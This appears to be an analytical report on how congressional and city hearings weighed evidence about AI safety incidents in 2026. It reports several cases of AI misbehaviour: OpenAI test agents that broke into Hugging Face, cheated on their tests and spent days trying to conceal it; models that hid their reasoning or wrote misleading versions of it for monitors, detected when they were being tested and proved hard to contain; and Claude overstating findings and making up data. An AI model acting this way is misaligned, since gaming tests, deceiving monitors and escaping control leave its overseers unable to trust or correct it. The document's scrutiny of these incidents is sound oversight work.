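Altman had declined to attend. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held "dozens of meetings" with members of both parties in recent weeks (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Five days is short notice for sworn testimony, although OpenAI had had Hawley's questions for three weeks.

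The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists no witnesses from the companies involved. Only one witness, METR president Chris Painter, led an organisation that had examined records of the breach. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had actually done. He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that he called the attack "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort, in which the agents worked out how to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying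 to conceal it.

Painter's evidence was the best the subcommittee heard, but METR had worked from what OpenAI let it see, using AI tools whose errors it could not rule out, as Casar had pointed out. Some of the evidence was also not new, including the figures of 1,200 and 700, which Casar had quoted from the published reports four weeks earlier.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, talked mainly about AI models in general. He said researchers had already seen models knowingly deceive people in pursuit of other goals, and models were improving faster than the tools for watching them. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly understand. "Minus 12 months," said Hobbhahn, referring to research from the year before on an OpenAI model whose written reasoning was not entirely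 in English or fully intelligible. That answer was based on observation, though not of the breach, while his statement that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years was a forecast.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the AI Futures Project, spoke mostly about the future. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a chance of about 50% that AI companies will have automated their whole research process by the end of 2028. His account of the breach relied on published reports. He argued that there had been several rogue groups of agents and that METR had been free to investigate only one. He compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park to look into one worker's death and not being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He has relevant experience from working at OpenAI, but he also has a side in the dispute, having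 left partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly.

The other two witnesses did not try to establish what had happened at OpenAI. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained how existing law might apply. People could sue for negligence or over a defective product, and the government could use the laws against unfair and deceptive practices. Criminal hacking laws are hard to apply because prosecutors usually have to prove that a person intended the crime. Ohm wanted Congress to consider strict liability for cases in which agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. A company would then have to pay for the harm even if it had not been careless, so the argument over recklessness would matter less.

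Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, described an attacker who had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI tried thousands of passwords and failed because the utility had changed the default ones. He said AI was making attacks quicker and easier but not necessarily creating new kinds. His account was useful evidence about people who attack with AI, but no person had ordered an attack in the Hugging Face case.

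The senators' disagreements were about policy. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Hawley wanted a simple rule: "if you break it, you pay for it". Andy Kim, the ranking Democrat, came closer to the missing facts when he worried that many incidents might never become public, but none of the five witnesses could have told him how many OpenAI had had.

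It is not publicly known whether OpenAI answered Hawley's questions by 1 October. No congressional subpoena seems to have followed, but the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had already announced its own subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August.

### Was OpenAI reckless?

The table sorts the main claims by how well the public evidence supports them.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | Agreed by all | Both companies disclosed it, and METR examined records of it |
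| OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May, and hacking tests resumed in July | Agreed by all | OpenAI's admission, which its critics accept and cite |
| The leaders who handled the July incident did not know what the signs meant | Company's account only | OpenAI's summary of its report |
| The breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data | Company's account only | The same summary |
| OpenAI has disclosed enough about the breach | Disputed | OpenAI calls its report detailed, while Hawley, Blumenthal and Casar say it withheld too much |
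| Resuming the tests was reckless | Disputed | Hawley's charge, to which OpenAI has given no direct public reply |
| The breach was part of a wider pattern | Disputed in extent | OpenAI admits to earlier episodes in May and June, and Blumenthal alleges many more |
| Monitoring was disconnected in earlier tests | Unknown | A Reuters report that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied by 2 September |
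| What became of the data and passwords the agents took | Unknown | Unanswered on 2 September, according to Casar |

In law, someone is usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway without good reason, and only negligent if they should have seen the risk but did not. According to Axios, Hawley accuses OpenAI of failing to take more drastic action once its researchers knew that their agents had gone rogue. That takes for granted how much the researchers knew, which is in dispute.

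Stanciuc argued that the charge "is not speculative", since the evidence for it comes from OpenAI. This is partly right. OpenAI's timeline shows that staff saw agents misbehaving in May and that tests resumed in July. Casar, citing the published reports, adds that security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that testing continued after both alerts. But in the same account, OpenAI denies that the people handling the July incident understood what was happening. A company's admissions against its own interest deserve more trust than its excuses, so it is reasonable to believe the timeline and reserve judgement on the denial, without treating it as disproved.

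Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI was running very capable hacking models with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and after the restart it took 11 days to notice that the agents were loose again. But it had weakened those safeguards to find out what the models could do, which is how a company learns what protection a model needs before release. It also responded to the July outage with repairs that it apparently thought were enough.

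The public evidence supports a charge of negligence fairly well. To show recklessness, Hawley would need evidence that someone approved the restart after reading and understanding the May team's observations. He had requested internal communications in the same letter where he used that word.

Some critics thought the inquiry was too weak. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) reported the view that it was "only a start". The day before the hearing, Toh (2026) argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, that the government must examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. On this view, Congress would learn little about how often agents escape, at OpenAI or anywhere else, even from proof that one manager restarted a test recklessly. Hawley had also asked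 for OpenAI's general policies and its handling of other rogue AI activity, but he held his hearing before the answers were due, and the public still does not know whether he got them.

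## How well do hearings establish facts?

Hawley's subcommittee questioned five witnesses about OpenAI's agents with no one from OpenAI present. Political scientists have studied tens of thousands of other hearings. The main studies measure factors that affect how likely a committee is to reach a true conclusion, such as who testifies, what kind of information witnesses give and how members question them. They do not compare what committees concluded with what turned out to be true.

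### Who testifies

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, draws on records of 74,082 House, Senate and joint committee hearings from 1960 to 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. About a quarter of the witnesses were federal officials. State and local governments supplied 11%, corporations 9%, think tanks and universities 8%, and trade associations 6%. Fewer than 3% were citizens who spoke for no organisation.

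Federal officials can usually testify from their own agency's records, but they can tell a committee less when the developer in a dispute holds most of the evidence.

Ban and colleagues compared how much analytical information different witnesses gave, meaning statements about a policy that evidence could show to be false. They counted words that tend to go with such statements in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, while unaffiliated citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap is modest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official would use about 32 more of these words than a citizen. The measure also cannot separate true statements from false ones, so an executive who gave the wrong failure rate for a safeguard would still score well.

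The chair has the final say over witnesses, although the minority party has had the right since 1970 to call its own on at least one day of a hearing. Ban and colleagues argue that chairs look for analysts when they have not yet committed to a position. They tested this on House hearings about legislation and found that committees with no particular bill in front of them invited larger shares of officials, researchers and company representatives. Once there was a bill, committees turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose reactions help members judge whether the bill can pass.

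Party control also affected who testified. When the president's party did not control the House, officials' share of witnesses was 2.6 percentage points lower. The share from think tanks and universities, which averaged 9.3%, was about two points higher. If the pattern holds after Democrats take over the House in January 2027, committees will hear from slightly fewer of President Trump's officials and slightly more academics. That might help AI hearings a little, if the academics have seen some of the evidence.

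*Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, reports that witnesses gave less analytical information in more polarised committees, and more of it when more members attended and spoke. Polarisation may not be the cause, since polarised committees may also take up different subjects.

It is uncertain how far the findings on invitations apply to AI inquiries, because the tests left out oversight hearings. A committee investigating a breach often has no bill to defend, which should leave it free to invite experts. But its chair may already have taken a position on who is to blame, as Hawley had before his hearing.

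### After Congress closed its technology office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of advice on new technologies. Committees, but not individual members, could request reports, and the office's staff helped them find scientists and make sense of experts who disagreed. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House eliminated the office's funding as part of a drive to shrink the government.

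Two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, had relied on the office most. They had requested 55 reports between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee had requested one. Ban and colleagues used the closure as a natural experiment. They compared the two heavy users' witnesses before and after 1995, then subtracted the change at other committees over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the committees equally.

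Before the closure, about 7.3% of witnesses came from think tanks and universities. Afterwards, that share fell by at least 24% (a little under two percentage points) at the two committees relative to the others, and it remained lower in the later Congresses the researchers followed. Ban and colleagues suggest that the committees could not replace the lost advice by inviting more outside scientists, because finding and preparing a scientific witness takes staff with time and knowledge.

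House Republicans also cut committee staff in 1995. If losing a staff member hurt a technical committee more than other committees, the estimated effect of closing the office would include some of the damage from the staff cuts. The estimate also depends on only two committees. It is fairly good evidence that a committee needs some expertise to find experts, but weak evidence of how much the office alone contributed. It also covers only who was invited, and nobody has shown that the two committees got more facts wrong afterwards.

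Still, an AI inquiry could face the same difficulty. Staff who do not know how developers monitor their agents will struggle to tell which engineer to question, or whether an outside expert's view is unusual. In 2019 the chair of the House science committee said that committee staff "are not a replacement for OTA".

### Six Senate hearings on AI

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings titled "Oversight of AI", which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages of testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies building it serve American values. She concluded that these ideas made strict regulation look impractical or even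 unpatriotic, and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

Leach's best example is a caveat that was dropped between two hearings. At the first, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was working towards tools that might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. Academics could be just as imprecise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, and Leach notes that he did not explain in the hearing what evidence he had used.

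Leach's argument is weaker on who took part. She writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts industry at ten witnesses out of sixteen, but her own appendix lists 21 people. She labels eight of them simply as technology industry, three as a mixture of industry and research, and two as formerly from industry. The others are four academics, three representatives of media businesses and a state election official. Industry was the largest group, but whether it was a majority depends on how one counts people such as Yoshua Bengio, a professor whom she lists as partly in industry.

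The direction of influence is also hard to establish. Leach quotes a senior Nvidia scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Booker may have picked it up from the industry in some other way, or it may have been a common expression in 2023.

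Leach did all the coding herself, so there is no check on whether another reader would have found the same three themes. She is open about having set out to look for hidden power in the way people talk about technology, and about her view that AI models copy rather than learn. A researcher who thinks this will tend to hear a forecast of great benefits as hype, and some of those forecasts look less far-fetched in late 2026 than they did in 2023. Her quotations show that a senator can present something as a hope in one hearing and as a fact in the next, but she gives no counts, so it is unclear how often this happens.

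### Questions and speeches

Members also use their time to make speeches. In 2021, Ju Yeon Park, one of Ban's co-authors, developed a "grandstanding score" that measures how strongly each statement by a committee member conveys a political message. Ban and colleagues describe low-scoring statements as mostly procedural remarks or attempts to get information. The score can therefore roughly separate members who are trying to learn something from members who are addressing voters. But a member can do both, for example by ending a speech with a question that produces a damaging answer.

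In *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) extracted questions and answers from the transcripts of 16,130 hearings held over about 20 years. To study partisanship, they trained a language model to predict the questioner's party from the text of a question alone, with speakers' names removed. The model was right 59.04% of the time, compared with 51.66% for always choosing the party with more questions.

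Party affects the wording of questions slightly, and the effect varies by committee. On the Veterans' Affairs committees, the model beat the simple guess by almost 11 percentage points. On the House Oversight Committee, which has a reputation for partisan fights, it beat the guess by only about two points, and on the Senate Commerce Committee by less than half a point. Rudra and colleagues suggest that both parties question witnesses aggressively on the Oversight Committee and differ mainly in whom they attack. If so, the wording could look neutral even when the choice of target is partisan.

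This research also does not show whether a question was good. Rudra and colleagues give the example of a member asking, "Isn't it true that your agency failed to act?", which they class as an accusation in the form of a question. It is, but a witness might still answer it with a date and a document. In the OpenAI case, members of both parties made much the same complaints. Party may matter less in AI inquiries than members' shared habit of stating conclusions before they have the evidence.

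### How the format shapes the answers

A member's five minutes of questioning include the witness's answers, so a witness who opens with a minute of general remarks about safety uses up a fifth of the member's turn. If ten members question five witnesses, one full round gives each witness about ten minutes on average, divided among members who may not have coordinated their questions. That is enough to get a company's position, but rarely enough to find out, for example, whether someone had disconnected the monitoring during a test, because the questioner first has to establish which monitoring, which test and who was on duty.

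What a hearing can establish also depends heavily on who testifies. On 3 March 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". According to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), three of the four witnesses came from companies that make medical AI, robots and industrial software. The fourth was a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. None came from a company that develops the most advanced general models.

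The Siemens witness said that industrial AI had halved machine downtime and brought the accuracy of quality control to 99.99%. Those figures may be correct, but Siemens sells the software, and a legislator would need to know which factories the figures described and what Siemens had compared them with. The subcommittee's chair, Ted Budd, asked all four witnesses whether easier access to government data would help them. That was a sensible question for people who use AI in their products, and the answers could help in drafting a bill. The hearing could not have tested a claim about the safety of a frontier model, because nobody there had built one. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had to argue for formal safety standards in writing the day before.

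OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all sent representatives to the New York City Council's AI hearing on 5 October. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* (2026) described it as a rare hearing of the full council, with ten AI bills under consideration. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had responded to a subpoena but would probably not send a representative. Former employees of three developers also testified.

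The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to give a numerical estimate of the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

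That was unfair to the first half of the answer. "I don't know" was accurate, because there was no agreed way to calculate such a number. The second half is harder to defend, since the size of a risk affects how much a city should spend on reducing it. But Dwyer also said that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. A better follow-up question would have been whether OpenAI had written such a case for the model it was training that month, and who outside the company had read it.

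The companies' choice of witnesses limited what the council could learn. Three of the four worked on policy, while Anthropic again sent the head of its red team. A policy executive can commit a company to a position but is unlikely to know what an alert showed on a particular night. KLVI's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026), a short AI-assisted summary from a radio station, adds that the companies could not guarantee that their systems would always obey safeguards, or that they would accept legal responsibility for harm. If the summary is accurate, their refusal to commit on liability was probably more useful to the council than any probability estimate, because one of the council's bills would let residents sue over weak safeguards.

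After a congressional hearing, members can usually send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record. These suit technical matters better than a five-minute exchange because witnesses can look up what they did not know at the hearing, such as how many times a model had escaped. But lawyers have time to polish the replies, and nobody can interrupt an evasive one. The public may also wait a long time to read them. Official transcripts, which usually include the replies, come out between two months and two years after a hearing, according to Rudra and colleagues. A company that sends no witness normally avoids such questions unless the committee writes to it separately, as Hawley did to OpenAI.

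### What hearings do besides finding facts

Hearings also direct Congress's attention to a subject, so it may be a mistake to judge them mainly by the facts they establish. Ban and colleagues counted five hearings that mentioned the coronavirus in January 2020, 39 in February and more than 50 in the first two weeks of March. At one of them, on 3 March, Senator Lamar Alexander questioned four senior health officials. He said his one goal was "accurate information" and that he believed most people in the United States were at low risk. Even well-chosen experts could not have settled how bad the pandemic would become, but Congress had begun working on it before most members foresaw the damage it would do.

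Hearings also put statements on record, and legislators use them. At the end of a September 2023 AI hearing that Leach studied, Blumenthal described the framework for legislation he was working on and said he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". Ban and colleagues present this as a hearing working as intended, with outside knowledge shaping a proposal. Leach would presumably see it as the problem, since part of the reasoning for the law came from the chief executive of a company it would regulate.

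They could both be right about how the testimony influenced Blumenthal. They differ over whether the influence was good, which depends partly on whether what Altman said was true, and the hearing had no good way to check that. The senators were also considering a bipartisan bill to deny AI companies immunity over content that breaks federal law, which is one piece of evidence against the idea that industry had captured them.

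The defence works best for promises and positions. Dwyer's standard for training new models is now public, and a council member, journalist or rival can ask OpenAI whether it has met that standard. The defence works less well for disputed events, because a transcript preserves mistaken accounts of a breach along with correct ones, and later speakers can quote either.

### Evidence on paper

Federal agencies collect views differently. An agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite written comments from anyone and consider them before it decides. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The study used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared the kinds of people and organisations that had written them.

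At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Tran and colleagues found little sign in the comments that companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, which is a common worry, though they point out that companies can also use lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

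Written comments also have weaknesses. About 42% of the research citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review when cited. More than half of the 779 commenters in one part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them produced 55% of these self-citations. The researchers did not check whether the sources supported the claims and could not tell what effect the citations had on regulators. They also counted businesses of all kinds, not only AI developers. A company describing its own incident might have first-hand knowledge and not need citations.

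Submissions can also enter the record without being acted on. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies at least have a legal duty to consider comments, whereas a committee can ignore testimony altogether.

For a dispute like the one over Hugging Face, neither a written comment nor a hearing is enough by itself. Anyone can send a comment without a chair's invitation, and readers can look up its sources, but its author does not have to answer follow-up questions. Members can ask follow-up questions at a hearing, but they often have to do so before anyone has checked the first answer. Witnesses usually give Congress a written statement in advance. If a committee required a source or an internal record for each factual claim in that statement,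 staff could check the most important claims before the five-minute rounds of questions began.

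## How much weight do insiders' accusations and developers' own warnings deserve?

When a developer holds the records, a committee often has to judge a claim partly by who is making it. In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress heard about AI safety from a researcher who had just resigned, unnamed employees, a coalition of public figures and the developers themselves. Five tests help sort such claims, and courts and journalists use versions of all of them.

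1. What could the speaker observe directly? An engineer who watched a safeguard fail is a witness to that failure. The same engineer's forecast for the industry is an opinion, though perhaps a well-informed one.
2. How specific is the claim? If it names a model, a date or a number, someone can check it and may find it wrong.
3. Do documents back it? Logs, messages and old versions of a policy don't depend on anyone's memory.
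4. What does the speaker gain or risk by making it? Someone who gives up money to speak is probably sincere, but sincere people are often mistaken.
5. Does an independent source agree? A source is independent only if it learned the fact some other way. Ten colleagues who heard the same rumour count as one source.

A claim can fail most of these tests and still be true, and it may justify a letter asking for records well before there is enough evidence to believe it.

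### Former employees in the Senate, 2024

On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held "Insiders' Perspectives", the last of the six AI hearings that Leach studied. The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff, and Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, who had worked on the responsible use of AI at Google and Meta. OpenAI had no witness, but the day before it had announced that a board committee would oversee safety and could delay a release.

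Saunders's claims deserve different amounts of weight. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's access controls would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He was in a position to know this, and the claim is specific enough to check against the company's security records. But he produced no documents, and no public evidence seems to have confirmed or refuted the claim since.

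He also warned that OpenAI's newest model, o1, was the first to show steps towards helping with biological weapons. He was repeating OpenAI's own test report, published five days earlier, so the claim was well documented but did not depend on his having worked there. Later evidence was consistent with the warning. By 2025, several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices with such weapons. He also forecast that AI might match people at most work in as little as three years, a period that ends in September 2027.

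Saunders's most general claim was that nobody knew how to keep such systems safe and under control. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two years later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This is the best later support for anything Saunders told the senators, because Hubinger worked for a rival of Saunders's former employer and still had a job to lose.

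Congress did not pass a safety law for advanced models after the hearing. The legislation that most clearly reflects the hearing is a whistleblower bill introduced in May 2025 and co-sponsored by Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican in 2024.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Associated Press's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

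He had spent three years as a researcher at the two companies, working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. He had been at Anthropic for four months, although Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story implied that he had spent all three years "at the lab". He told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

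That is much weaker than the post. The two are consistent if Coxon thinks that joining the race is irresponsible in itself. Stanciuc reads him roughly this way, as saying that the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure on it. Still, a committee looking for an example of Anthropic already having cut corners would not have got one from him.

Coxon did describe one thing he had seen himself. He told Mills that models detect when researchers are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Developers' logs could show how often this happens, and the answer affects how far anyone can trust a safety test. This would have been a better subject for Congress to ask about than his prediction of human extinction, which attracted most of the attention.

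His motives look good. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from making the company sound powerful. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI as well. He offered no documents to support his accusations.

Two Anthropic colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The three had worked at the same company and had probably read much of the same research, so their agreement on extinction is not independent confirmation. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is stronger evidence because it concerns his own job. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", which makes it harder to dismiss him as someone with a grudge.

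Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called that week for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". His call did not address Coxon's accusation that the company was acting irresponsibly under existing rules. Nor was it simply a concession, since Gold and Wu found that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of Senate Commerce Committee talks that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself.

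Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week.

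Coxon does not seem to have caused all this. Senator Ted Cruz was already working on a bill with the majority leader, John Thune, who had said in July that he had been working on one "for quite a while", according to Reuters' *AI could kill all humans* (2026). By 15 September senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Such a rule does not depend on whether Coxon was right, because companies would have to produce the evidence he lacked.

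Few members tried to test his claims. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and supported a select committee partly because it would be "a waste" to have their own staff learn a lot about AI. When Hawley's subcommittee met three weeks later, neither Coxon nor Hubinger was among the five witnesses.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also said it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

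Constantin (2026), in *Not a safe AI company*, pointed out that the signatories listed on the site include Nobel laureates, three Fields medallists and people who normally disagree about AI. By 24 November there were more than 1,000 signatories. But 1,000 signatures are only slightly stronger evidence about Anthropic than ten, because most of the signatories had never worked there and were judging the same public material.

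Some also had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on openly available models. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" the coalition. A week later its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said the centre had led the statement.

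These interests matter less than they would in Coxon's case, because anyone can check the charges against documents. The charge about safety pledges is fairly well supported. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. According to a critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's reason was that blindly following such a rule while competitors pressed ahead would not make the world safer.

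Anthropic announced that change in a blog post, so "quietly" is wrong. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, says the policy had always allowed for revision, but concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". That concession supports the coalition's complaint about branding. The later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, has sections on published risk reports and external review, so Anthropic had not given up on safety commitments altogether.

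The lobbying charge also has a factual basis. In October, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft put months-old public proposals into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see them in that form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found the terms bad and the explanation inadequate. Anthropic's lobbying is therefore not in dispute, but whether it was selfish is a matter of interpretation.

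The conclusion is less well supported than the charges. A company can break promises and lobby for its own interests and still run its models more safely than its rivals do. The coalition's text contains no test results and does not mention the intrusions by Anthropic's own models that summer, which would have been more direct evidence about safety.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has answered the statement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered much the same challenge in October, when an advocate asked why anyone should trust the company. He replied that building AI responsibly at the frontier creates a "race to the top", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). Congress could test this theory of how rivals will behave by asking which of Anthropic's safety practices other companies had copied, and whether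 any had copied the decision to drop the pause. No committee seems to have opened an inquiry into the charges.

### The espionage report

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an AI-run spying campaign that had used its own product. The company had its own logs but not the victims', so its report was good evidence of how much of the work the AI had attempted but weaker evidence of how much damage had followed.

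Some of Anthropic's claims were more precise than its evidence. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, but didn't publish a method that others could use to repeat the calculation. It also wrote at first that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is far less alarming. This was most likely an honest mistake, but outsiders could not have caught it because they had no logs.

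Murray's complaint about the missing technical traces is therefore mainly that nobody could confirm the report independently. Anthropic said it had notified the authorities. The House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), could have asked the agency in a closed session whether it had received the traces and whether they matched any known Chinese group. The committee's public hearing that December also covered cloud and quantum computing, which left less time for questions about the attack.

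### Admission or advertisement?

American courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for a "statement against interest", which is so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. By the same reasoning, a developer deserves more belief when it reports its own failure than when it reports a success.

This reasoning does not hold when the failure also makes the product look impressive. If spies choose Claude Code for their work, it must be good at hacking, and banks and governments may want to buy the same ability for defence. The Associated Press noted that sceptics see companies' warnings as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated this suspicion and said his warning was not a "marketing stunt".

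One way to tell the difference is to split a warning into its parts and ask which would hurt the developer if people believed them. In the espionage report, the claim that AI had done most of the work made the product look capable. It deserves less trust than the admissions that hackers had talked their way past the safeguards and that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Anthropic also announced in September 2026 that it had blocked accounts using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). The attempts were embarrassing, but catching them reflected well on the company, so a committee should ask Anthropic how many it thinks it missed.

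The weight an admission deserves also depends on whether the facts would have come out anyway. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in when OpenAI admitted responsibility, so the admission harmed OpenAI less than it seemed to. The later admission that staff had seen warning signs in May was more damaging, because few people outside the company could have known about them.

Some warnings are legal precautions rather than admissions or advertisements. About 100 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's share prospectus concern risks, according to Newsroom America. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence that executives are frightened.

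Action that sets a developer back is usually better evidence of concern than a warning. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the chief executives of leading developers called for a slowdown in September. Their companies could keep training at full speed after that call and still get credit for concern. In November an Anthropic spokesperson pointed to delays in training a recent model while the company improved security. Members could ask when the delays happened, who ordered them and what changed before training resumed. If the answers hold up, the delays deserve more weight than written warnings.

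### What unnamed employees can establish

The company mentioned the delay in its reply to an anonymously sourced report. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

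Mills presumably knows who the two dozen sources are and can judge whether they were in a position to know. Readers can't apply most of the five tests, because they don't know which sources had seen a test fail and which had heard about it, or who owned shares in Anthropic, which had gone public five days earlier. Some of the sources on the debate over new training worked outside the companies. Two dozen is a lot for a news story, but several may have been describing the same meeting.

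The report is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies. Their replies are consistent with this. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The report also gives a committee good reason to request particular records, starting with the results of the containment tests. It cannot establish how many employees share the fears, how often a model escaped control, or what executives intended.

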